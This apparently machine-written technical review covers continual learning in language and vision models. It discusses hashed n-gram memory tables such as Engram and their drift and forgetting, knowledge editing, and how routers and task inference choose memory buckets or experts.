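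Using several memory layers also weakens the protection that frozen keys provide. Gupta and colleagues placed memories in layers 6, 12 and 18. Changing a value in layer 6 can change the hidden states that reach layer 12, and therefore the queries computed there. An old text may then select different slots in the later memories, even though the keys and the ordinary weights are frozen. This couldn't happen in Lin and colleagues' model because it had one memory layer.

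## Can hashed word-sequence tables let language models keep learning?

Some recent language models contain a large table and select its rows by hashing the last two or three tokens. As with any fixed address function, later training can't change which rows a text selects, but rewording the text can.

### How Engram reads its table

Researchers at Peking University and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a table of this kind, called Engram, in January 2026. Its purpose was efficiency. Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that an ordinary transformer spends several of its early layers recognising names and set phrases that span more than one token, which a table could supply directly. At each token, Engram works as follows:

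1. It replaces each token with a simplified version, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens and applies several hash functions, or heads, to each sequence. Every head has its own table and selects one row from it.
3. It joins the selected rows into one vector e and computes a key k = W<sub>K</sub>e and a value v = W<sub>V</sub>e.
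4. It compares the key with the current hidden state h to get a gate α between 0 and 1, and multiplies the value by α.
5. It mixes in the gated values from a few earlier positions and adds the result to the hidden state.

Each head multiplies the token numbers by fixed constants, combines the products with XOR and divides the result by the number of rows in its table. The remainder is the row number. XOR compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever exactly one of them has a 1. Suppose a head has the constants 3 and 7 and a table of 11 rows. For the tokens 5 and 9, the products are 15 and 63, their XOR is 48, and the remainder is 4. The tokens 8 and 5 also lead to row 4, so the two pairs collide. But a second head, with the constants 5 and 3 and a table of 13 rows, sends the first pair to row 2 and the second to row 0. With several heads, two sequences can share some rows and still retrieve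 different vectors.

The gate handles the collisions that remain, as well as phrases with more than one meaning. "The bank" selects the same rows in a text about rivers as in one about loans, but the hidden state also reflects the earlier text. The gate is

$$\alpha=\sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(k)}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where d is the length of the vectors and RMSNorm, apart from a learned scale, rescales each vector to length √d. The gate therefore depends only on the angle between the two vectors. With d = 1,024, a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.96, a cosine of 0 gives 0.5, and a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.04.

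The addresses depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the earlier layers are running. A table of 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed the model by less than 3%. Cheng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a table and compared it with a model of the same size and computation per token but without a table. The table raised scores by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Two later models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also have word-sequence tables, and other researchers have begun to use such tables to store new knowledge.

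### A table that the model barely used

Building a table into a model doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models, Metis-1.6 Logos and Metis-1.6 Praxis, that a single researcher trained from scratch with hashed tables modelled on Engram. In Logos, the table had 1.77 billion parameters and the rest of the model had 10.2 billion. During training, both models learned to close their gates. After pretraining, the average gate value was between 0.0001 and 0.0031 at every point where the table fed into the network. Deleting the table from the finished Logos lowered its loss by less than 0.001, and Vollmer released both models without their tables.

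Vollmer suggests two untested explanations. The table may have had little to add because the models' first layers already combined each token with the three before it. Each head also had only about 1.7 million rows for 805 billion tokens of training text, so many unrelated sequences shared rows and made the retrieved vectors noisy. The result may not hold for other models, because an error in the training code made the attention layers use a different optimiser from the one Vollmer intended.

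Closed gates would seriously hinder continual learning, because a gate of 0.003 lets only 0.3% of a new row's contribution reach the hidden state.

### Learning seven languages in sequence

Wu's *Representation Drift* (October 2026) reports the most detailed test of continual learning with such a table. Wu used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers and 125 billion parameters outside its table. Each layer has many feed-forward networks, or experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The table adds 320 million rows of 160 numbers each, or 51.2 billion parameters. For every token, the second layer reads 16 rows, eight looked up using the last two tokens and eight using the last three.

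The model learned to inflect words in Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic, in that order. Each example gave a word's dictionary form and a grammatical description, and the model had to produce the matching form. It saw 5,000 examples per language once each, and Wu tested it on 64 words per language that were not in the training data. Wu compared three ways of training:

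- Table only: training changes the table rows that the current language's examples read, and everything else stays frozen.
- Shared LoRA: one adapter trains on all seven languages in turn.
- Merged LoRA: each language trains a new adapter, which Wu adds permanently to the model's weights before the next language begins.

To find out how far each method disturbed the rest of the model, Wu recorded the hidden states that entered the output layer on 128 mathematics problems and 64 coding problems, which were not part of the training. Drift is the size of the change relative to the original:

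$$\text{drift}=\frac{\lVert H_{\text{after}}-H_{\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert H_{\text{before}}\rVert}$$

If a hidden state moves from (3, 4) to (3, 5), the change has length 1 and the original has length 5, so the drift is 20%. The table below gives the results after all seven languages. The original model solved 71 of the mathematics problems and 51 of the coding problems.

| | Table only | Shared LoRA | Merged LoRA |
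|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on mathematics | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Drift on coding | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| Mathematics problems solved, of 128 | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Coding problems solved, of 64 | 55 | 52 | 55 |
| Average rise in loss on earlier languages | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.157 |
| Accuracy on each language just after training, averaged | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Accuracy on all seven languages at the end | 57% | 66% | 69% |

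Training only the table disturbed the model least. Drift on mathematics reached 25% after the first language and stayed between 21% and 26% afterwards. It stayed level because the later updates largely reversed one another, not because they were small. If the seven changes had been at right angles to one another, the total drift would have been 69%. With shared LoRA, drift on mathematics grew from 46% after the first language to 97% after the last. With merged LoRA, it started at 45%, peaked at 76% after the fifth language and then fell.

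Merged LoRA drifted far more than the table but solved 23 more mathematics problems than the original model, so drift doesn't necessarily harm performance. Part of the gain came from how the answers were formatted. The scoring program couldn't find a final answer in 56 of the original model's responses, compared with 33 for merged LoRA and 96 for shared LoRA. The mathematics scores therefore reflect answer format as much as mathematical ability. Training the table left the model's behaviour closest to the original. It failed ten mathematics problems that the original had solved, solved seven that the original had failed, and still solved every coding problem that the original had solved.

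The table did not protect the earlier languages. A rise of 0.305 in the loss means the model gave each token of a correct answer about 26% less probability than it did just after learning that language. The reduction for merged LoRA was about 15%. Wu also measured drift on each language's own test prompts, from the end of training on that language to the end of the experiment. It averaged 39% for the table, 38% for shared LoRA and 30% for merged LoRA. This drift correlated closely with forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across the 18 combinations of language and method. Drift on general problems did not predict which method would forget most.

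This happened because the languages shared rows. Training on one language changed between 51,000 and 150,000 rows, of which between 1,277 and 4,911 had also been used by earlier languages. These shared rows included those for the fixed wording of the prompt, which the model reads in every example. Training therefore changed the contents of some of the rows an old prompt used, even though the prompt's address and the layers that processed it stayed the same. This violates the second condition of the no-change guarantee.

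The table also learned less. After training on Northern Sami, the model got 13 of 64 words right with the table, compared with 32 with shared LoRA and 31 with merged LoRA. According to Wu's later work, the model could already get ten right without any training. In Navajo, the scores were 6, 23 and 23. The table therefore had less accuracy to lose, which makes its later losses look smaller. Average accuracy on the first six languages fell by 7.3 percentage points for the table, 11.7 for shared LoRA and 7.0 for merged LoRA.

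The methods also had very different capacities. A LoRA adapter contained 2.79 billion trainable parameters, while training on each language adjusted between 8 and 24 million numbers in the table. All three methods used the same learning rate, which may have been too low for the table. Wu suggests raising it and freezing the rows for the prompt's wording.

These results support Wu's advice to store new knowledge only in the table if the priority is to leave the original model unchanged. But merged LoRA finished with the best accuracy on the seven languages and did at least as well as the table on general problems. The case against merged LoRA depends on its drift eventually doing harm, which the seven tasks did not show. All the results come from one order of languages and one random seed.

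### Adding a table to an existing model

Wu repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B, which has no table, by adding one whose rows all started at zero, so the model's existing knowledge did not depend on it. With the table, average drift on general problems was 6%, compared with 30% for merged LoRA and 51% for shared LoRA. Loss on earlier languages still rose by 0.69, compared with 0.89 for shared LoRA and 0.46 for merged LoRA. The comparison with merged LoRA isn't fair, because it had more training data.

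A new table can also be made to have no effect on unfamiliar text. *When to Adapt* (2026) describes an adapter that adds hashed tables to four layers of a frozen model, Qwen3-4B, to specialise it in a subject. A mask records which rows are empty. If the current words select an empty row, the mask removes it so it doesn't affect the hidden state. A learned gate then weakens rows that don't fit the context, and a fixed factor of 0.2 limits the effect of the rest.

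### Delta N-gram: writing without gradients

In *Representation Drift*, each update to the table required gradients from the whole network. Wu's next design, Delta N-gram, writes to its removable patch while the model is in use, without gradients. A small network called the writer, with 4.1 million parameters, determines what to store. After the main model processes a block of text, the writer uses the model's hidden states to produce a target value v and a gate β between 0 and 1 for each position and hash head.

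A common sequence can select the same row many times in one block, so the method averages the requests. If n requests select row j, its patch Δ<sub>j</sub> becomes

$$\Delta_j\leftarrow(1-w)\,\Delta_j+\frac1n\sum_a\beta_a v_a,\qquad w=\frac1n\sum_a\beta_a$$

Suppose a patch is at 0 and receives two requests, one with a target of 4 and a gate of 0.5, the other with a target of 2 and a gate of 0.25. Then w is 0.375, and the patch rises to 1.25. If the same block kept arriving with the same targets and gates, the patch would approach 3.33, between the two targets. If the method added the gates instead of averaging them, 20 requests with gates of 0.25 would multiply the old patch by −4, and repeated writing would make it grow without limit.

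Wu trained the writer in advance on 100 million tokens of ordinary text. The writer stored each part of a document and learned from how well the main model then predicted the next part. After this training, Wu froze the writer's weights.

The writer did store something about what it read. For 64 news events, Wu had it read an early report and then measured how well the model predicted a later report on the same event. Storing the early report lowered the loss on the later one by 0.068 per token, from 1.84. Storing a report on a different event also lowered the loss, so only 0.024 of the reduction was specific to the right report. After the writer had read 16 unrelated articles, the total reduction was 0.063 and the specific part was 0.013.

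It did much worse on the seven languages. Writing the examples lowered the number of correct answers by 12 across all 448 test words. At the end, the model answered 125 correctly, compared with 255 after gradient training, and it could reproduce only 103 of the 448 examples that the writer had stored. After each language's examples had been written, accuracy on it fell by an average of only 0.26 points over the rest of the experiment, compared with 7.29 when gradients trained the table, but the model hadn't learned the languages to begin with. A second version of the writer, which used its own stored patch while reading, did slightly better, with a net loss of seven answers and 129 correct at the end.

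Drift on general problems was also higher than with gradient training, at 42% for mathematics and 24% for coding. Because every change belonged to a known row, Wu could trace most of the early-layer drift on mathematics to eight rows. All 128 mathematics prompts ended with "Solution:" and a line break, so their last two tokens, a colon and a line break, selected the same eight rows, one for each head. Every language example contained "Input:" followed by a line break, so the writer had changed those rows 35,000 times. Their patches had grown to 4 to 12 times the size of the original rows.

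Setting those eight patches to zero cut drift on mathematics from 188% to 3% in the second layer, and from 42% to 19% at the output. The patches had also lowered the loss on the mathematics solutions from 0.904 to 0.846, and zeroing them raised it back to 0.902. Wu proposes limiting each patch to a fixed multiple of the original row's size, but has not tested whether this would preserve any of the benefit.

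### Facts that work in only one wording

Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, tested whether a model can answer questions about a fact stored in a table. They added two hashed tables to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and froze the original model. They then trained the additions on 50 invented facts, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". One version trained only the table rows. Another also trained the shared matrices that turn rows into keys and values. They ran each version with and without a penalty for changing the tables' output on ordinary text.

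Every version completed all 50 sentences correctly, but none gave an exactly correct answer to any question about the same facts.

| Version | Sentences completed | Questions whose response contained the answer | Other questions that drew a trained answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows only | 100% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Rows only, with penalty | 100% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Rows and shared matrices | 100% | 28.7% | 31.3% |
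| Rows and shared matrices, with penalty | 100% | 22.0% | 22.0% |

GPT-2 scored zero partly because it tends to continue a text instead of giving a short answer. The third column is fairer, since it counts any response that contains the right answer. By this measure, training the shared matrices appears to help. But the model was also asked about 50 invented subjects it had never trained on, and the last column counts how often it gave an answer from one of the trained facts. That count rose just as much, so many of the apparent successes may come from a general tendency to repeat trained answers.

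The addresses explain much of the failure. The prompt "Altherion was founded in the year" ends with tokens that the model was trained on. At the end of such prompts, all 24 heads in each table selected trained rows for all 50 sentences, but at the end of the questions, none of the heads did. The stored facts could still have an effect through earlier words, such as the name "Altherion", but this was rarely enough.

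The same addresses can also retrieve the wrong fact. The last three words of that sentence, "in the year", don't identify Altherion, so a sentence about the founding of any other place selects many of the same rows. When the model completed sentences about the 50 untrained subjects, between 68% and 81% of its completions contained an answer from a trained fact.

Training slightly raised perplexity on ordinary text, by 0.09% when it changed only the rows and by 0.34% when it also changed the shared matrices. The penalty roughly halved these increases without affecting the completed sentences.

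Gao and colleagues also wrote to the tables of two much larger models. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they tried to make a chosen token the most likely continuation of each of 132 prompts. The chosen token was already the most likely for 39 prompts, and it became so for the other 93. But they restored the table after each attempt and checked only the first token of the answer, so this doesn't show that the table could hold 93 new facts at once. Six attempts with a weaker method on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced one success and made one previously correct prediction worse.

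Wu found the same dependence on wording in Delta N-gram. In a small early version, the writer was trained specifically to make stored facts usable for answering questions. This version still answered all 16 test questions correctly after a second fact was written, whereas writing with gradients preserved only two to four answers. But when Wu reworded the questions and kept the names, it got two right, the same as with an empty memory. The reworded questions shared only about 6% of their rows with the stored text.

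Wu then had the full-size version read ten long dialogues and answer 1,540 questions about them. It replied "No information available" to every question, whether it had stored the right dialogue, a different one or nothing. The same model scored 57 out of 100 when the whole dialogue was in its input. The last few tokens before an answer belong to the chat format. The dialogues didn't contain those tokens, so the writer had never changed the rows they select.

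This isn't a limit of the table itself, because the model got 57% of the answers right with the same frozen layers when the same table was trained by gradient descent on the seven languages. Wu thinks the writer's training is the more likely cause. Training on text continuation rewards storing what follows a phrase and retrieving it when that phrase recurs, but answering a question requires retrieving information after a different phrase from the one it was stored under.

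### Writing a fact under many wordings

One remedy is to store each fact under as many wordings as possible. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, do this in LongCat-Flash-Lite, another language model with word-sequence vectors. Their method has three steps:

1. The model generates several wordings of the fact, with varied words just before the name of its subject.
2. The method finds one change to the memory's output, at the last token of the subject's name, that makes the model give the new answer for all the wordings.
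3. It works out how to change the vectors of all the word sequences that end at that token so that together they produce this change.

The third step has to handle sequences that several facts share. Let A be a matrix with a row for each wording and a column for each word sequence, containing a 1 where the wording uses the sequence and a 0 elsewhere. Let B contain the changes needed for each wording. The method finds the updates U, with one row u<sub>j</sub> per sequence, that minimise

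$$\lVert AU-B\rVert^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

The penalty λ<sub>j</sub> is higher for short and common sequences, because many unrelated texts also use them. Suppose a wording uses a common sequence with a penalty of 1 and a rare one with a penalty of 0.1, and the total change should be 1. The solution changes the common one by 0.08 and the rare one by 0.83, so most of the fact is stored in the rare sequence, where it is less likely to affect other texts.

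Cai and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements that a model has to adopt, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of the memory. These are the success rates after 2,000 changed facts.

| Method | Wording used for editing | New wordings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning at every token | 93.9% | 40.7% | 66.6% |
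| Fine-tuning at the subject's last token | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Most of the improvement on new wordings came from changing the vectors that the extra wordings used. About 2% of the new wordings used none of the vectors that had been changed for their fact, and these accounted for half of the remaining failures. After 5,000 changed facts, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general language tasks.

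The model could also use the changed facts to answer questions that combine several facts, provided it reasoned in writing first. Its accuracy was then nearly three times that of the best competing method. Writing out an intermediate step produces the words that select the changed vectors, so the model can use the new fact in the next step.

These results show that a fact stored under exact word sequences can be recalled in more than one sentence. But the tests rely on the subject's name, and a question that only describes the subject would probably not retrieve the changed vectors. The method also assumes each word sequence has its own vector, so the tests don't cover the collisions that occur in a hashed table. And someone has to identify each fact and its subject before editing, which is much easier for a list of corrections than for a stream of ordinary text.

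### Personal facts and indirect questions

A further difficulty is using a stored fact to answer a question that doesn't mention it. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, gives the example of a user whose cardiologist is Dr. Elena Vasquez. An assistant should be able to name the cardiologist, and also take this fact into account when the user asks where to go for a heart check-up.

Li trained small language models with Engram tables; the largest model had 1.22 billion parameters. Li stored each user's facts by changing the table rows for a trigger phrase, about 16 rows per fact. For a user with many facts, the method adjusts all the rows together, because the model reads several of them at once and they would otherwise interfere. The hash depends only on the words, so two users with the same trigger phrase would select the same rows. The system can keep their facts separate by loading only the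 current user's rows for each request.

The main advantage of table rows was that they barely affected the model's performance on unrelated text, raising average loss by only 0.00005 bits per byte. Using a separate LoRA adapter for each user raised it by 1.78, which more than tripled the loss. Li reports a ratio of about 33,000 between the two increases over three training runs, but it is that large mainly because the table's effect was almost zero. The adapters also trained for 1,500 steps on each fact, so gentler training might have done less damage.

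Storing the facts in rows didn't teach the model to reason with them, so Li added one LoRA adapter, shared by everyone and trained on other users' facts and questions. The combination answered indirect questions 5.6 times as accurately, on average, as a separate adapter for each user. Separate adapters did better in four larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that could already follow instructions. There, they improved average performance on indirect questions and made it worse for at most 20% of users.

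## What happens when the wrong memory is selected?

Even if a bucket's contents are intact, they don't help when the system reads a different bucket. This is why Cheng's hypernetwork failed almost completely when given the wrong task label. If an experiment measures only accuracy, a routing error looks the same as forgetting.

### Task prediction and class prediction

Suppose each class belongs to exactly one task. The probability that input x belongs to class j of task k is then

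$$P(k,j\mid x)=P(k\mid x)\;P(j\mid x,k)$$

Here P(k | x) is the probability that x comes from task k, and P(j | x, k) is the probability of class j within that task. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* bases its analysis on this formula, which applies to any class-incremental classifier, with or without separate storage. For example, split MNIST puts the digits 2 and 3 in one task. If an ordinary network gives an image a probability of 0.5 for "2", 0.2 for "3" and 0.3 for the other eight digits together, it has implicitly given that task a probability of 0.7, and "2" a probability of 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 within it.

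Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the classification loss is the loss from predicting the task plus the loss from predicting the class within it. If the image is a 2, the two losses are 0.357 and 0.336, which add up to 0.693. Neither loss can be negative, so a low loss on one can't make up for a high loss on the other.

The same multiplication gives a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose a system chooses the right bucket 80% of the time, is 95% accurate when it does, and always fails otherwise. If the two kinds of error are independent, overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. Eliminating every error within tasks would raise this to only 80%, while eliminating every routing error would raise it to 95%. The loss is smaller when tasks share the same possible answers, because the system can use the wrong bucket and still give the right answer by chance. With two possible answers,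 this would happen about half the time, raising overall accuracy to about 86%.

### Expert Gate

One way to infer the task is to test how well a small model of each task's data fits the input. *Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) trains a separate network, or expert, and an autoencoder for each task. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and tries to reconstruct the input from that code. With a one-number code, it might reconstruct the points (1, 1) and (3, 3) perfectly but turn (2, 0) into (1, 1), the nearest point on the line through those points, with an error of 1.41.

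Expert Gate's autoencoders compress features from a pretrained image network into 100 numbers. For each test image, the system runs every autoencoder and uses the expert whose autoencoder has the lowest reconstruction error. Training a new autoencoder requires no data from earlier tasks.

Expert Gate chose the right expert for 99.2% of images from three tasks (indoor scenes, birds and flowers). Adding cars, aircraft and human actions lowered this to 97.6%. A classifier trained to recognise the task from all six datasets at once was right 97.8% of the time, so doing without old data lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Using the expert with the most confident answer gave an average accuracy of 48.7%, compared with 67.3% for Expert Gate, because networks are often confident about images unlike any they trained on.

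These six datasets look very different. On split MNIST, which has just five tasks but similar images across them, *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* reports an overall accuracy of only 43.2% for Expert Gate. Similarity between tasks can therefore matter more than their number.

### Choosing a supermask by its confidence

Wortsman and colleagues infer the task from the entropy of the network's output, which is low when the network is confident. The obvious method is to run the input through the network once with each mask and keep the most confident result, but 2,500 masks would need 2,500 runs. Their faster method blends all k masks, giving each a weight α<sub>i</sub> of 1/k, and computes one output p with entropy H. It then selects the mask whose weight would lower the entropy fastest if it increased:

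$$p=f\Big(x,\;W\odot\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_iM_i\Big),\qquad \text{chosen mask}=\arg\max_i\left(-\frac{\partial H(p)}{\partial \alpha_i}\right)$$

Finding the right mask takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many masks there are. On permuted MNIST, a small network averaged 93.65% accuracy after ten tasks and 93.45% after 2,500. The researchers counted every answer from a wrong mask as an error, so the method must have found the right mask at least 93% of the time.

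The method depends on extra units in the output layer. MNIST has ten classes, but the networks had 100 or more output units. The extra units are never the correct answer, so each mask learns to keep their scores low on its own task's images, but not on those of other tasks. In a larger network with 25 output units, accuracy fell from 82% after ten tasks to 57% after 250. With 200 units, it fell only from 96.3% to 95.7%.

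Similar tasks required more images to identify. To distinguish 36 tasks that differed by rotations of 10 degrees, the team used 128 images known to come from the same task and eliminated half of the remaining masks at each step. Average accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 98.0% for separately trained networks. The number of images mattered even more when they inferred the task for BatchEnsemble on permuted MNIST. Between 10 and 250 tasks, accuracy stayed at about 92% with 128 images but fell from 66% to 56% with one image at a time.

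Many systems receive unrelated inputs one at a time, so they can't pool evidence in this way. In *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, CIFAR-10 was split into five tasks, and the one-step method reached 50.2% accuracy on single images. Running every mask and choosing the class with the highest score raised accuracy to about 62%. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that task inference fails when a network is too confident with the wrong mask.

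### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector is trained to recognise inputs unlike its training data. If each task's network could reject images from all the other tasks, only the correct network would accept each image. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* proves that good detection for every task makes good task prediction possible, and vice versa.

To test this, the researchers trained each supermask with CSI, a detection method that treats rotated copies of the training images as examples from outside the task. The table compares the results with those of ordinary supermasks and gives lower and upper bounds on the percentage of images routed correctly.

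| Test | Training | Accuracy with label | Accuracy without label | Images sent to the right mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | Ordinary | 96.6% | 62.4% | 62–66% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CSI | 98.7% | 86.0% | 86–87% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Ordinary | 87.9% | 44.6% | 45–57% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CSI | 93.0% | 65.1% | 65–72% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Ordinary | 91.6% | 34.7% | 35–43% |
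| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | CSI | 95.3% | 60.2% | 60–65% |

The ranges follow from the two accuracies. With 20 tasks and ordinary training, the system classified 34.7% of images correctly, and it must have chosen the right mask for all of these. It may also have chosen the right mask for some images that it then misclassified, but these make up at most 8.4% of images, the share it misclassified when given the label. It therefore chose the right mask for between 34.7% and 43.1% of images.

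Dividing CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks instead of ten made classification within each task easier, because the network had to choose among five classes instead of ten. Overall accuracy still fell, because choosing the right task became harder when its mask had to score higher than 19 others instead of nine. Accuracy can fall even when detection of individual tasks improves. With CSI, the probability that a task's network gave a random image from its own task a higher score than one from another task rose from 86.8% to 88.3%, but accuracy without task labels fell from 65.1% to 60.2%.

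Separately trained masks may also produce scores on different scales. The team used a few stored images from old tasks to learn a multiplier and a constant that adjust each task's scores. This added only 0.3 points for supermasks on the 20 tasks, but 3.4 points for hard attention to the task, the learned gating method that Masse and colleagues tested.

Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that a standard detector does not use helpful information available to a continual learner, namely what it has learned from other tasks and any examples it has stored from them. Their method uses this information to predict the task from a likelihood ratio.

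### Ambiguous inputs and nearest keys

Some inputs don't contain enough information to identify their task. A photograph of people in a room could belong to Expert Gate's indoor scene task or its human action task. In the extreme case, two tasks require different answers to the same image, and a router given only the image can't select the correct memory for both.

Aljundi and colleagues tried using more than one expert for uncertain images. They converted the reconstruction errors to probabilities and used every expert with a probability above 0.1. This sent 3.7% of images to several experts and raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.2%. However, they scored only the answer from the correct task's expert, so the result doesn't show that the system could have chosen between the answers.

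Systems that select the nearest key, such as the prompt pool L2P, face the same ambiguity. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, note that these systems can retrieve the wrong prompts, which can lower accuracy on old classes. L2P's overall accuracy doesn't show how often it retrieves the wrong prompts. Its tasks can share prompts, so there may be no single right prompt to compare with the one it selected.

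### Routers that forget

A learned router is a classifier whose classes are the buckets, so it can forget too. *Scene-Adaptive Continual Learning for CSI-based Human Activity Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a system that recognises human activities from wireless signals, with a separate expert for each location. After training an expert, the system trains the router to select it. If the router trained only on examples from the new location, the correct choice would always be the new expert, and the router might start sending old inputs there as well. The system prevents this by mixing in a small number of stored examples from earlier locations, so the router depends on replay even though the experts stay frozen.

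Even if the old part of the router is frozen, adding experts can shift old inputs toward the wrong expert. Suppose an old input gives two experts scores of 2 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a new expert scores 3 on the same input, the old experts' weights fall to 0.24 and 0.09, and the new expert gets 0.67. The old experts and their scores haven't changed, but most of the weight now goes to an expert that never trained on this kind of input.

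Guo and colleagues found this pattern in SEMA, an earlier image classifier that adds experts as it learns. Some images from its first task activated experts added for much later tasks. To prevent this, they store the average and variance of the router's inputs for each old class and use them to generate artificial inputs. During each new task, they also train the router to give the old experts the same weights as before on these inputs, and to give every newer expert a weight of zero.

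On ten tasks made from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of objects, this raised final accuracy from 75.2% to 78.6%. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 59.7%. As a side effect, the router may rely too much on old experts for new tasks. Adding a penalty for overusing any expert raised the two scores to 79.4% and 61.8%. Old classes also can't benefit from what newer experts learn.

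Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Token's Dilemma*, traced the problem to individual tokens in a model that answers questions about images. They froze the older parts of the model and trained new LoRA experts and the new part of the router on a second task. They then sorted that task's tokens by whether the router gave more weight to the new experts, the old experts or neither. When they trained only on tokens routed mainly to the new experts, the model learned the task well and forgot little. Training only on the ambiguous tokens, where the router favoured neither group, taught the model little and still harmed its performance on the first task.

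Zhao and colleagues also attribute forgetting to tokens that favoured the old experts, but the evidence is weaker, because keeping those tokens away from the new experts barely changed forgetting. Their final method steers both groups of tokens away from the new experts during training. On a sequence of eight tasks, they report that it raised average final accuracy by more than 7% and reduced forgetting by 12%.

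### Queries that drift in deeper layers

A router can also select a different expert when its input changes, just as a drifting query can select a different key. Mixture-of-experts models often have a router in every layer, so a different selection in an early layer can alter the selections in later layers, even if all the routers are frozen.

*SAME* (2026) argues that this drift is stronger in deeper layers, so they need more protection. In a model with eight experts, the first layer used them almost equally for every task. By layer 20, the most-used expert had a weight of 0.148 on one task and 0.242 on another, where equal use would give each expert 0.125. These figures are only indirect evidence for the claim, because they show how routing differs between tasks, while drift is a change over time for the same input.

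In *PASs-MoE*, Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how routing changed as a model learned new tasks. The model answered questions about images and text, and it learned seven tasks in sequence using a fixed set of six LoRA experts. For each old task, they compared the routing weights on the same inputs just after the model learned the task and after it had learned all seven. The weights changed more with a standard router than with their own method, and final accuracy on old tasks was lower with the standard router. But the experts also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from routing.

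### New data in an old bucket

Choosing the wrong bucket at test time spoils one answer, but choosing it during training can overwrite what the bucket already stores. Freezing each bucket after its task prevents this, but the system then has to detect when it needs a new bucket.

Wortsman and colleagues tested a rule for deciding when to create a new mask, using permuted MNIST with no task labels during training or testing. The system converts the entropy gradients for its k masks to probabilities with the softmax function. If the largest probability is below 1.125/k (0.1125 for ten masks), the system treats the data as unfamiliar and creates a new mask.

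The system made this choice every 100 batches and learned about as well as it did with labels during training. Accuracy was 93.45% after 2,000 tasks but fell to 92.54% after 2,500, when the system reached its limit on the number of masks. The rule worked on permutations, but setting the threshold is harder for similar tasks. If the threshold is too low, new data will overwrite an old mask, and if it is too high, the system will create several masks for one task.

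### Mixing buckets or using none

A system can reduce the effect of a wrong choice by using several buckets at once. Hou and colleagues compared a router that used only the highest-scoring experts with one that mixed all six. They also tested the two parts of their own method, which they added to the mixed version.

| Method | Average final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One shared LoRA adapter | 28.2% | −22.1 points |
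| Only the highest-scoring experts | 32.4% | −15.3 points |
| All experts, weighted by a router | 43.4% | −6.6 points |
| All experts, weighted by their own responses | 46.3% | −4.2 points |
| The same, with protection for important weights | 48.5% | −2.2 points |

Part of the reason may be that hard selection can change abruptly. If two experts' scores change from 2.0 and 1.9 to 2.0 and 2.1, a system that uses only the highest-scoring expert switches completely from the first to the second. In a mixture, the first expert's weight falls only from 0.52 to 0.48.

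The last two versions have no separate router. They give an expert with LoRA matrices A and B a higher weight if A produces a larger output for the current hidden state. Training can still change A, and therefore these weights, so the full method also penalises changes that matter for earlier tasks.

With mixing, tasks are no longer strictly separated, because every task can change every expert. The results also come from a single random seed, and they don't show that mixing is better when each task has its own frozen expert.

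*Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (Lou, Fu and Yu, 2026) keeps finished experts frozen and combines several of them. Each task adds an expert, a router and a small classifier in every layer. For each image, the system selects the two tasks whose classifiers have the lowest entropy, and each task's router then selects up to three experts. An old router has no outputs for experts added after its own task, so it can't send inputs to them, but the system can still select the wrong routers.

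One expert, shared by all tasks, is always active, so an image sent to the wrong experts still gets some general help. This shared expert changes slowly as the system learns new tasks, so outputs for earlier tasks can change. After 100 tasks, the method's final accuracy was 8.2 points higher than that of TUNA, an earlier method that also uses adapters. On a sequence of 301 tasks, it also beat the other methods tested. These gains don't show how often the method selected the right experts, because the methods differ in other ways.

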